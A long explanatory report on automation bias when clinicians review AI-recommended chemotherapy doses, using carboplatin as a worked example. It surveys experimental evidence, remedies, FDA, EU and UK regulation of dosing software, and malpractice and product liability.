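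Time pressure seems to matter less than expected. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct answer after seeing wrong AI advice. Wrong advice was more persuasive than the 7% suggests, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned correct answers, though it appeared to make the errors larger. Interruptions made no clear difference in the 2017 prescribing experiment either, so giving pharmacists more time may not be enough.

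Language models also write fluently, and a well-argued recommendation may seem more reliable than a bare number. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. An experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), comes close to a direct test. Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

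Rare errors are harder to stay alert for. A pharmacist who checks 50 orders a day will see two or three wrong ones a day if 5% are wrong, but only one every two working weeks if 0.2% are. Most experiments cannot reproduce such low error rates, because they need enough errors to measure anything. In an experiment in Pakistan, half the recommendations shown to one group of physicians were wrong, which gave them reason to become suspicious. Reviewers who see hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may be more trusting.

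Finally, reviewers may lose skill if they rarely work out doses themselves. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* describes this as a long-term risk, based on early interviews and earlier reviews, not on measured performance. For carboplatin, losing the habit of asking whether creatinine is stable would be much more dangerous than forgetting how to do the arithmetic, which any calculator can do.

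### Does a confidence score help?

A good confidence score should make reviewers more careful when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 30 American pharmacists, who compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI. Half the pharmacists saw only whether the pills matched on features such as colour and shape, while the other half also saw a chart of the AI's uncertainty. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.46% to 79% so that the pharmacists would meet enough errors.

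| Situation | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The figures are the share of correct decisions by the pharmacists. The second row matters most for safety, but each pharmacist saw only two bottles of that kind. The gap between 76.7% and 83.3% is therefore the difference between 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30, which could easily be chance. Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty chart also rejected more of the correct drugs that the AI had approved.

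Comparing two pictures is also much easier than finding a missing blood result. If the software's chart for the invented patient showed little uncertainty about 400 mg, the pharmacist would have nothing on the screen to contradict it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 trial, found a clearer benefit from a different kind of score. In the trial, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

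The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families, so it did not depend on ChatGPT's rating of its own answer. This is probably better than using a model's stated confidence, unless all three models share the same outdated source. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of the rating from that of the benchmark figure.

An AI's confidence score can change how sure reviewers feel as well as what they choose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The effect on choices may be smaller. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions with AI partners, the confidence displayed did not strongly predict whether they switched answers.

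### When the score is wrong

An overconfident score can be worse than no score. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of them without a score, so 8 errors get through. With a score, they catch 90% of the errors in low-confidence orders and 50% of those in high-confidence orders. If 15 of the 20 wrong orders have low scores, 4 errors get through. If only 3 do, 8.8 get through, because reviewers check the other 17 less carefully than they would without a score.

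Reviewers could in principle learn to discount inflated scores. *Learning to Trust* (2026) explains that people have to compare the scores with the outcomes over many cases, then change how they respond. Participants in its experiment found out immediately whether each judgement was right. A pharmacist who approves 400 mg for the invented patient may never find out that it was too much, especially since low blood counts are a common side effect of the correct dose.

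Reviewers may keep accepting wrong recommendations even when they get clear feedback. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from treatment results that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The paper notes that participants probably assumed the AI had already been validated. Hospitals should therefore measure the accuracy of the AI's confidence scores themselves instead of expecting staff to discover it on the job.

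### Explanations and citations

Explanations alone do not reliably protect people from wrong advice, although they appeal to clinicians and regulators. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, listing the factors behind a recommendation influenced the dose no more than the recommendation alone. How useful doctors said the explanations were was also unrelated to how closely they followed the advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

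In other research, explanations helped. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians were better able to correct a model's errors when it explained the reasoning behind its diagnosis. The results may differ partly because some explanations are easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, a reviewer can easily check "Creatinine 0.9 mg/dL, three weeks old", but a paragraph on why carboplatin suits ovarian cancer would not help them find a dosing error.

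Citations can help reviewers or mislead them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that linked its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, whether the physician kept the right answer depended heavily on the citations.

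| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At least one supports the wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians judged the citations themselves, so the comparison was not randomised. Wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been harder to recognise as wrong. Still, the risk for dosing is clear, because an agent could cite the correct carboplatin guideline but apply it to the wrong creatinine result. A pharmacist who opened the citation would find the correct formula and could miss the error.

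### How AI can reduce errors and still increase harm

AI can make fewer mistakes than clinicians and still let more of them reach patients, if reviewers become less likely to catch them:

errors reaching patients = errors made × (1 − share caught)

The figures below are invented and refer to 1,000 orders.

| Situation | Wrong orders | Share caught | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 90% | 5 |
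| With AI, weaker checking | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| With AI, better checking | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| With more accurate AI, weaker checking | 10 | 60% | 4 |

In this example, an AI that makes 20 errors per 1,000 orders reduces the number of errors that reach patients only if reviewers catch more than 75% of them. If reviewers catch only 60%, the AI has to make fewer than 12.5 errors per 1,000 orders.

The catch rate can fall even if reviewers are as careful as before, because AI can also change the kinds of errors they face. Suppose 40 of the original 50 errors are obvious, such as a misplaced decimal point, and 10 are subtle, such as an outdated blood result. AI with a reliable calculator might remove 30 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, leaving 10 of each.

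| Situation | Obvious errors (share caught) | Subtle errors (share caught) | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 (97.5%) | 10 (60%) | 5 |
| With AI, equally careful reviewers | 10 (97.5%) | 10 (60%) | 4.25 |
| With AI, less careful reviewers | 10 (90%) | 10 (30%) | 8 |

In the second row, the overall catch rate falls from 90% to 79%, even though the reviewers are just as careful and patients are slightly safer. The harm in the third row comes from automation bias. A hospital therefore needs to measure how often reviewers catch each kind of error. It also needs to know how large the missed errors are, because four severe overdoses could do more harm than eight small ones.

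### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. Liu, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems*, interviewed 13 hospital pharmacists about an AI tool for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. Each pharmacist chose a regimen for eight cases, then saw the AI's recommendation. It differed from the pharmacist's choice in 88 of the 104 cases, and the pharmacists kept their own regimen in 69 of those.

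Most of the pharmacists had said the tool could improve their decisions, but they wanted to know the reasons for its doses and the risk of following them. The study did not establish which doses were right, so some rejections may have been wise.

In studies where the researchers knew the right answer, clinicians still rejected a lot of good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who initially disagreed with the AI went on to accept its diagnosis 79.2% of the time. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted the AI's diagnosis, but in only 31.7% of those where they rejected it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for early changes in the oesophagus disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases.

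Reviewers may accept wrong recommendations partly because of how confident they are in their own judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42%. This helps a reviewer who is right to reject wrong advice, but if the invented patient's oncologist is sure of her own calculation of 400 mg, she may dismiss a correct warning that the dose should be 302 mg.

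Rejecting recommendations also takes time. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' study would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If reviewers behaved the same way with 1,000 orders, 20 of them unsafe, they would stop about 17 unsafe orders and 284 safe ones. Only about one stop in 18 would prevent an unsafe dose. Pharmacists reviewing carboplatin orders would probably stop fewer safe orders, because carboplatin has a standard dosing formula, whereas the best treatment for the study's intensive care patients is uncertain.

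### Remedies and their costs

Asking reviewers to record their own dose before seeing the AI's is the remedy with the most research behind it. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier work in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. It did not eliminate the problem in Chanda and colleagues' study, where physicians also answered first but still relied too much on the AI. Deciding first may also make reviewers defend their own dose, as the pharmacists in Liu and colleagues' study mostly did.

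If the invented patient's pharmacist takes the creatinine from the order, she will enter 400 mg, see that the AI agrees, and feel more certain of the wrong dose. At three minutes an order, the extra step would take 50 hours per 1,000 orders. A hospital could limit it to first cycles and to patients whose kidney function has changed.

Showing a range for the dose adds almost no time to a review. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites earlier research in which people made better decisions with a range and a best estimate than with the estimate alone. But a range based on the invented patient's old creatinine result would still make 400 mg look safe.

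A probability of overdose may be more useful, though reviewers will interpret it in different ways. In Liu and colleagues' interviews, one comment suggested that a 70% chance of overdose could justify a change, while in another the required figure was 95%. The invented patient's 73% chance at 400 mg would meet the first threshold but not the second. A hospital would have to agree on a threshold in advance.

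Hospitals could also require reviewers to give a reason for accepting a recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which gives the idea some indirect support. No trial of AI dosing appears to have tested it, and busy staff might write "dose appropriate" every time. Requiring them to enter the latest creatinine value and its date would be better. This takes a few seconds, and a reviewer who types a date from three weeks ago may realise that she needs a newer result.

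A hospital could plant test errors to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the true rate is probably between 46% and 72%. Even the top of that range is below the 75% needed in the earlier example, so the hospital would know it had to improve its checks. The tests should include outdated blood results as well as tenfold overdoses. They take up staff time, and the software must prevent any test order from reaching a patient.

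Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A low rate, like the roughly 3% in the PRECISE trial, can mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A perfect reviewer would override only those 20, a rate of 2%. A reviewer who overrode 20 at random would have the same rate but would usually catch none of the errors. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to recalculate the doses in a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations, using the original laboratory results.

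## What regulators require of software that recommends a dose

Regulators decide what a developer has to show before selling software that recommends a dose. In the United States, the developer normally needs the FDA's permission to market the software if it counts as a medical device, but the FDA may never examine software that doesn't.

### The four US criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations) from device regulation. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria in the table. The interpretation here comes from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on 29 January 2026. It is not legally binding, but it indicates when the FDA is likely to act.

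| Criterion | What it means | For a carboplatin dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | The software does not analyse medical images, raw test signals or patterns such as a heart trace | A creatinine result is acceptable, a CT scan is not |
| 2. Information | It works with medical information about the patient, or with sources such as guidelines and drug labels | Age, weight, creatinine and the hospital's protocol |
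| 3. Role | It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement | It offers the oncologist options |
| 4. Review | The professional can examine the basis of a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on it | It shows the creatinine result and the formulas |

The limit on inputs can be hard to apply. A single laboratory result is medical information, but a series of results can be a "pattern", and software that analyses patterns is a device. The FDA treats repeated tests over 24 hours for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, as a pattern. Yet it exempts software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood panel, which includes creatinine, to suggest intravenous fluids. Software that compares the hypothetical 70-year-old woman's two creatinine results, three weeks apart, should therefore meet the criterion. This would be less clear if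 the software tracked her creatinine every few hours to see whether the level was still rising.

### A ranked list, one regimen and an exact dose

The FDA judges each function of a product separately, so an agent could be exempt when it lists drugs and a device when it calculates doses.

| Output for the invented patient | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs | Exempt, if the oncologist can review the basis for the ranking |
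| "Carboplatin with paclitaxel" | A device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules |
| "Carboplatin 302 mg, confidence 94%" | Arguable, and probably a device if it shows nothing else |

In one of the FDA's examples, software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved drugs for the patient's cancer by their reported results. To be exempt from regulation as a device, it has to explain how it selected the studies and ranked the drugs, provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, and show the warnings on the drug labels. In another example, software ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but is a device, because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. A language model that ranked drugs from its training alone would not meet these requirements either.

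Software that recommends a single regimen fails the third criterion, because the FDA considers that a specific treatment output or directive goes beyond supporting the clinician's decision. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic and software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single care pathway.

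Lawyers disagree about this allowance. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that software with a single recommendation can now count as a non-device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, argue that it still fails the criterion and that the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. Their reading fits the text better, and the difference matters because the FDA can withdraw the allowance. According to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*, the agency has already shifted once, loosening in the 2026 guidance some of the positions it had defended in January 2025 when it rejected a formal petition.

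It is unclear whether the allowance covers the invented patient's regimen. Carboplatin with paclitaxel is standard treatment for ovarian cancer, but some oncologists would give the paclitaxel weekly or add bevacizumab, which blocks blood vessel growth in tumours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide when only one option is "clinically appropriate". The antibiotic example suggests a generous reading, since more than one antibiotic would often work.

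None of the FDA's examples covers software that shows a clinician an exact dose. The argument for calling such software a device is that few treatment outputs are more specific than 302 mg. The closest comparison is radiotherapy planning software. The FDA considers the plan a specific treatment directive even though a professional reviews it, but that software would be a device anyway because it also analyses scans.

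A developer could argue, however, that the drug label supports an exemption. The FDA exempts software whose recommendations on a drug's use follow the current label, and the carboplatin label includes the Calvert formula. Once the oncologist has chosen a target AUC and a way to estimate kidney function, the formula gives only one dose, so the developer could claim that only one option is appropriate. That claim is weaker if the software makes those choices itself, because three accepted methods give the invented patient 302, 307 or 332 mg.

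A developer could also show all three doses as a list of options. This would resemble the lists that the FDA exempts and show the oncologist how much the dose depends on the method. But a list based on the patient's old creatinine result would offer 400, 415 and 435 mg, which are all too high, and it would look just as acceptable under the third criterion.

The fourth criterion offers more protection. A screen that shows only "Carboplatin 302 mg, confidence 94%" would almost certainly fail it, because the oncologist could not examine the basis for the dose. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, explain how users should obtain them, and describe the method and how they validated it. It also wants the software to flag missing or unexpected values. In a lung disease example, the software shows the date of the patient's measurements. A dosing tool could do the same for creatinine,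 but the FDA sets no limit on how old a result can be.

Software can also fail this criterion when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation. Most chemotherapy can wait a few hours for a repeat blood test, so dosing software should usually pass. Covington notes that the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

### Probabilities and confidence scores

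Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score or probability for a specific disease failed the third criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger report that the agency has since deleted that statement. It has not exempted such scores, but it lists several for which it does not intend to enforce the rules. One predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Another estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The cardiovascular score would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted events in the next 24 hours or used genetic data of unproven relevance.

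The scores in the FDA's examples all describe a risk to the patient. The guidance does not address confidence scores, which describe how reliable the software's own output is, so adding "94%" to a dose doesn't clearly change the software's regulatory status. A probability of overdose, such as the invented patient's 73% at 400 mg, is closer to the FDA's examples.

In its guidance, the FDA recommends that developers report their validation results and identify any groups of patients in whom the software is untested or its accuracy varies widely. These reports would be a good place for calibration results, with separate figures for patients whose kidney function was changing. But the FDA does not specifically ask for calibration there, so exempt software could display a confidence score that nobody has tested.

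### Dosing software that the FDA has cleared

The FDA has long treated even simple dose calculators as medical devices. Innolitics' *REACH ACCESS TELEMEDICINE DOSE CALCULATOR (K142123)* reproduces the record of a calculator that the FDA cleared in September 2014. A clinician enters the patient's weight and the dosing parameters, and the software does the multiplication. The FDA placed the calculator in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes, under a regulation written for lung-function calculators.

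The company used the 510(k) route, in which a developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It submitted only bench tests, and said in its intended-use statement that the software does not check whether the dose is appropriate. If the FDA regulated software that performs multiplication as a device, an agent that selects a creatinine result and then calculates a dose would seem to qualify too. However, this clearance came two years before Congress created the exemption, so it does not settle whether such an agent would count as a device now.

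More recent clearances don't settle the question either, because each product would probably have been a device for another reason. *FDA clears Dexcom Smart Basal for insulin optimization* (Boyle, 2025) describes software that adjusts long-acting insulin using a continuous glucose sensor, whose readings the FDA counts as a pattern. HIT Consultant reports the clearance of software for intravenous insulin in hospitals, where decisions are often urgent.

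UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the closest precedent involving a language model. According to Innolitics, the app was cleared on 23 December 2025, and its maker announced the clearance on 25 June 2026. The app gives instructions directly to patients, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption for clinicians' software.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the UpDoc software works. A health professional sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the target blood glucose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. The software uses the professional's settings to calculate the dose and tells the patient what to take. The summary doesn't mention a language model, but Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that one handles the conversation while a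 fixed algorithm determines the dose.

The FDA also agreed in advance that UpDoc may add new insulins, change the maximum dose professionals can set, or start calculating doses for meals. In every case the dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. Readings from a new data source must match manually entered values exactly.

The FDA cleared the app without requiring a clinical study. The company submitted software tests, a risk analysis, cybersecurity documents and studies of whether patients and professionals could use the app safely. The clearance is therefore evidence of careful engineering, but it does not show that patients do better with the app.

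A carboplatin tool could copy UpDoc's design. The oncologist would set the target AUC, the kidney function equation and the cap, ordinary code would calculate the dose, and a language model would explain it. The remaining weakness would be that the tool could use the wrong input. UpDoc works from readings supplied by the patient or a glucose meter, whereas a carboplatin agent may have to choose between two creatinine results in a long record. If it accurately copied a three-week-old result, a test for exact data transfer would not detect that the result was old.

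### The European Union and the UK

European device law has no comparable exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Official EU guidance lists chemotherapy planning systems that calculate a patient's dose as an example of a medical device. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in Class IIa or higher. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and in Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A carboplatin overdose can be fatal, so software that recommends carboplatin doses could be in Class III. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any software in Class IIa or higher.

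According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an AI system that is itself a medical device is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act if device law requires that outside assessment. A dosing agent built on a language model would almost certainly be high-risk. A simple Calvert calculator would normally fall outside the AI Act because people wrote all its rules, but it would still be a medical device.

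Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. A display that hid the date of the invented patient's creatinine result would be hard to reconcile with these duties. The Act does not generally require two people to confirm an output, although it does for some uses of remote biometric identification. Chemotherapy standards already go further than the Act on two-person confirmation.

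These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, entered into force in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before. High-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as those in employment or education, have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

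The amendment also lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. It narrows the definition of a "safety component", so that features for convenience or efficiency do not make a system high-risk. This change would make little difference to a dosing agent, because the agent is itself the device. Hospitals must take measures to support staff knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

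The rules may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with only a limited role for the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the proposal would also lower the risk class of some software. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with member states would follow.

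In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to guide treatment. British device rules derive from older EU directives, which put much software in the lowest risk class and let its makers certify it themselves. The EU's AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. In England, NHS standards require both the developer and the hospital to record the hazards of clinical software and what they have done to reduce them.

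### What the oncology societies ask for

Professional societies can set expectations for software that regulators exempt. In 2025, the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published what Knauer and colleagues describe as the first structured guidance on the safe use of language models in oncology. ESMO divides the models into those for patients, those for clinicians, and those that work in the background of a hospital's systems. For clinicians' tools, ESMO asks for formal validation, openness about limitations, and a person who remains accountable for each decision. It asks hospitals to test background systems before use, monitor them, and revalidate them when data sources or processes change.

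A dosing agent would belong to two of these groups, because it answers the oncologist and extracts data from the record in the background. The old creatinine result would enter during extraction, which the oncologist does not see. A hospital that validated only the final answers on tidy test cases could miss the problem. ESMO's guidance covers tools that assist people under supervision and leaves autonomous agents to future work.

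ASCO's six principles for AI, published in 2024, cover transparency, informing patients and clinicians, fairness, accountability, oversight and privacy, and keeping care centred on people. ASCO says clinicians and patients should know when AI contributes to a decision, and institutions should have policies that protect clinicians' freedom to decide. It also expects developers to take responsibility for their models' decisions. The principles are broad and set no accuracy threshold for a dose. A hospital would have to turn them into specific rules, such as requiring every AI dose recommendation in the record to carry a label and the date of each input.

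### Lighter or stricter regulation

Supporters of lighter rules argue that regulation can make software worse. Covington describes how the 2022 guidance seemed to require a list of options even when only one was appropriate. Under such a rule, developers of dosing software could add inferior options to avoid having it classed as a medical device. Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace conference paper from 2004.

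The newer experiments with wrong advice and missing warnings strengthen the FDA's concern, although Cooley is right that the citation is old. They give less support to the FDA's claim that urgency makes automation bias worse. If people also defer to software when they have plenty of time, the exemption for non-urgent tools rests on the doubtful assumption that clinicians who can review a recommendation will do so.

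In Europe, the main argument for lighter rules is that they would reduce duplication. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the industry association prefers a single route through device law, and Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) argues that targeted guidance under existing device law could handle many of the concerns about AI. Duplication is a reasonable objection to two sets of paperwork on the same risk, but a less convincing reason to drop a requirement that device law does not already cover.

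Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They note that the agency changed its policy without first seeking public comment, and that risk scores can endanger patients if not properly validated. European civil society groups have also warned that loosening the AI Act could harm consumers (Underwood, 2026, *AI Act Updates Risk ‘Consumer Harm’ From Medical Devices*).

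The case for stricter rules is stronger for chemotherapy dosing software than for most decision support software, because one wrong dose can kill. Makers of exempt software also have no duty under device law to report injuries to the FDA, so several hospitals could see the same error without anyone connecting the cases. After notice and public comment, the US government can bring exempt software back under device regulation if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

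Regulating dosing software as a medical device would not by itself ensure that it is tested on conflicting blood results. The FDA cleared the 2014 calculator on bench tests and UpDoc without a clinical study, and neither review had to cover a choice between such results. A regulator could require developers of carboplatin software to test it on records with conflicting creatinine results and publish the findings, which would cost far less than a clinical trial.

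## Who answers for harm when a recommendation is followed

Suppose the 70-year-old woman receives 400 mg of carboplatin instead of 302 mg, and two weeks later she is in intensive care with severe bleeding. An AI agent proposed the dose, an oncologist signed the order, a pharmacist approved it and two nurses gave the infusion. No court appears to have ruled on a chemotherapy dose recommended by AI. Any answer about who is liable therefore rests on the general law of medical negligence and defective products, a few early cases about other AI systems, and experiments with members of the public acting as jurors.

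### Four kinds of responsibility

Causal contribution is the broadest kind of responsibility. Everyone who would have prevented the overdose by acting differently contributed to it, including the nurse who connected the infusion and a programmer who left the date of the creatinine result off the screen.

Moral responsibility also depends on what people knew, what they should have known and what they could have done. The nurse confirmed that the bag matched the order and had no reason to doubt the dose, so few people would blame her. The programmer would be harder to excuse if a tester had warned that users could not tell old results from new ones.

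Professional accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it to the patient, an employer or a licensing body. The pharmacist may have to account for approving 400 mg even if the patient recovers and never sues.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it does not always coincide with blame. A company may have to pay for a defective product that it made with care, while someone whose careless error does no harm can be blamed without being liable. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 framework for medical responsibility, argues for assessing product defects, organisational failures and professional fault separately, because they may have different legal bases.

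### What the patient has to prove

An oncologist owes her patient a duty of care, so a malpractice case usually depends on whether she breached it and whether the breach caused the injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) contrasts American cases, where a lay jury commonly decides after hearing experts from each side, with German ones, where the judge relies heavily on an independent expert.

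In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) write that American courts ask what a reasonably prudent physician in the same specialty and circumstances would have done. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the practice, a test from the *Bolam* case of 1957. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that opinion must also have a logical basis. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) adds that following official guidance usually gives a doctor strong evidence of reasonable practice, and that a doctor who departs from it has to explain why.

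Under either test, an oncologist has some freedom in choosing a carboplatin dose. The accepted methods give the invented patient slightly different doses, and a court should accept any of them. Few experts would defend 400 mg if this morning's creatinine result was in the laboratory table, especially since the ADDIKD guideline recommends recalculating after such a large change.

Causation can be harder to prove than the error, because severe bleeding also happens at the correct dose. Courts generally ask whether the error more likely than not caused the harm. If an overdose simply adds cases to those that would have occurred anyway, the probability is:

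probability that the error caused the harm = 1 − (risk at the correct dose ÷ risk at the dose given)

The probability that the error caused the harm exceeds 50% only if the error more than doubled the risk. In the Boston study, severe platelet shortages were about 3.5 times as common in patients who had received too much carboplatin, which gives a probability of 71%. But that ratio was very uncertain, so the probability could be anywhere from 1% to 92%.

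A patient who received too little drug would have a weaker case. In the seminoma trial, the relapse rate was nearly twice as high on the reduced carboplatin dose as on the full one. Even if chance played no part in that difference, a man who relapsed on the reduced dose could show only a 47% probability that the reduction caused his relapse. English law generally requires more than 50%. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a late diagnosis had cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years without disease from 42% to 25%, and he lost because he would probably not have been cured anyway. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance.

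### Clinicians and hospitals

The table outlines the claim against each party. In every case the patient also has to prove harm and causation.

| Party | Duty | What the patient must prove | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist | Reasonable care in choosing and signing the dose | A reasonable oncologist would have looked for a newer result | Competent colleagues would have done the same with the same information |
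| Pharmacist or nurse | Reasonable care in their own check | That check should have caught the error | The error lay outside the check, or the system hid it |
| Hospital | Answering for its employees, and reasonable care with its systems | An employee was negligent, or the hospital chose, tested or supervised the software badly | It tested the software on its own records and acted on warnings |
| Developer | A reasonably safe product, with adequate warnings | A defect in the design or the warnings | In the US, it warned the doctor; in the EU, nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
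| Supplier of the language model | A component without defects | The model itself was defective and made the product unsafe | The developer's design or instructions caused the defect |

Most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. The article adds that doctors may be liable for following a flawed recommendation now and, if using AI becomes standard care, for ignoring a good one later. Berz argues that better average accuracy should not by itself oblige doctors to use an AI system; the hospital must first have endorsed it, and the doctor must have enough information to judge its output. Her article covers diagnostic software, not language models, but a doctor needs that information just as much when an agent may have read the wrong blood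 result.

The pharmacist's liability depends partly on the hospital's rules. If they require pharmacists to recalculate the dose from the creatinine value on the order, a pharmacist who did so correctly has a good defence, and the fault lies in the rules. A nurse would seldom be liable for an error in the dose calculation, but might be liable for harm if the patient reported three days of vomiting and the nurse told nobody.

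American hospitals generally have to pay for their employees' negligence. But many of their doctors are independent contractors, so patients also sue over the hospitals' own failures. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital must maintain adequate equipment, select and oversee its medical staff, and enforce proper rules for patient care. A patient could argue that these duties include testing an AI dosing agent on records with conflicting blood results. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* describes a similar but more direct rule in Romania, where a hospital may be liable for negligence in selecting, implementing or supervising an AI system.

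*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* suggests treating AI as a subordinate whose supervisor is responsible for its mistakes. Berz objects that AI systems are not employees but tools that distant companies design and control. Her objection is persuasive because a hospital can retrain a pharmacist but may have no way to change how a developer's agent searches a record.

### Developers in American law

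An injured American patient could claim that the software had a defective design or that the developer failed to warn about its risks. The learned intermediary doctrine limits failure-to-warn claims. Under this rule, which comes from drug cases, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor has met its duty to warn the patient.

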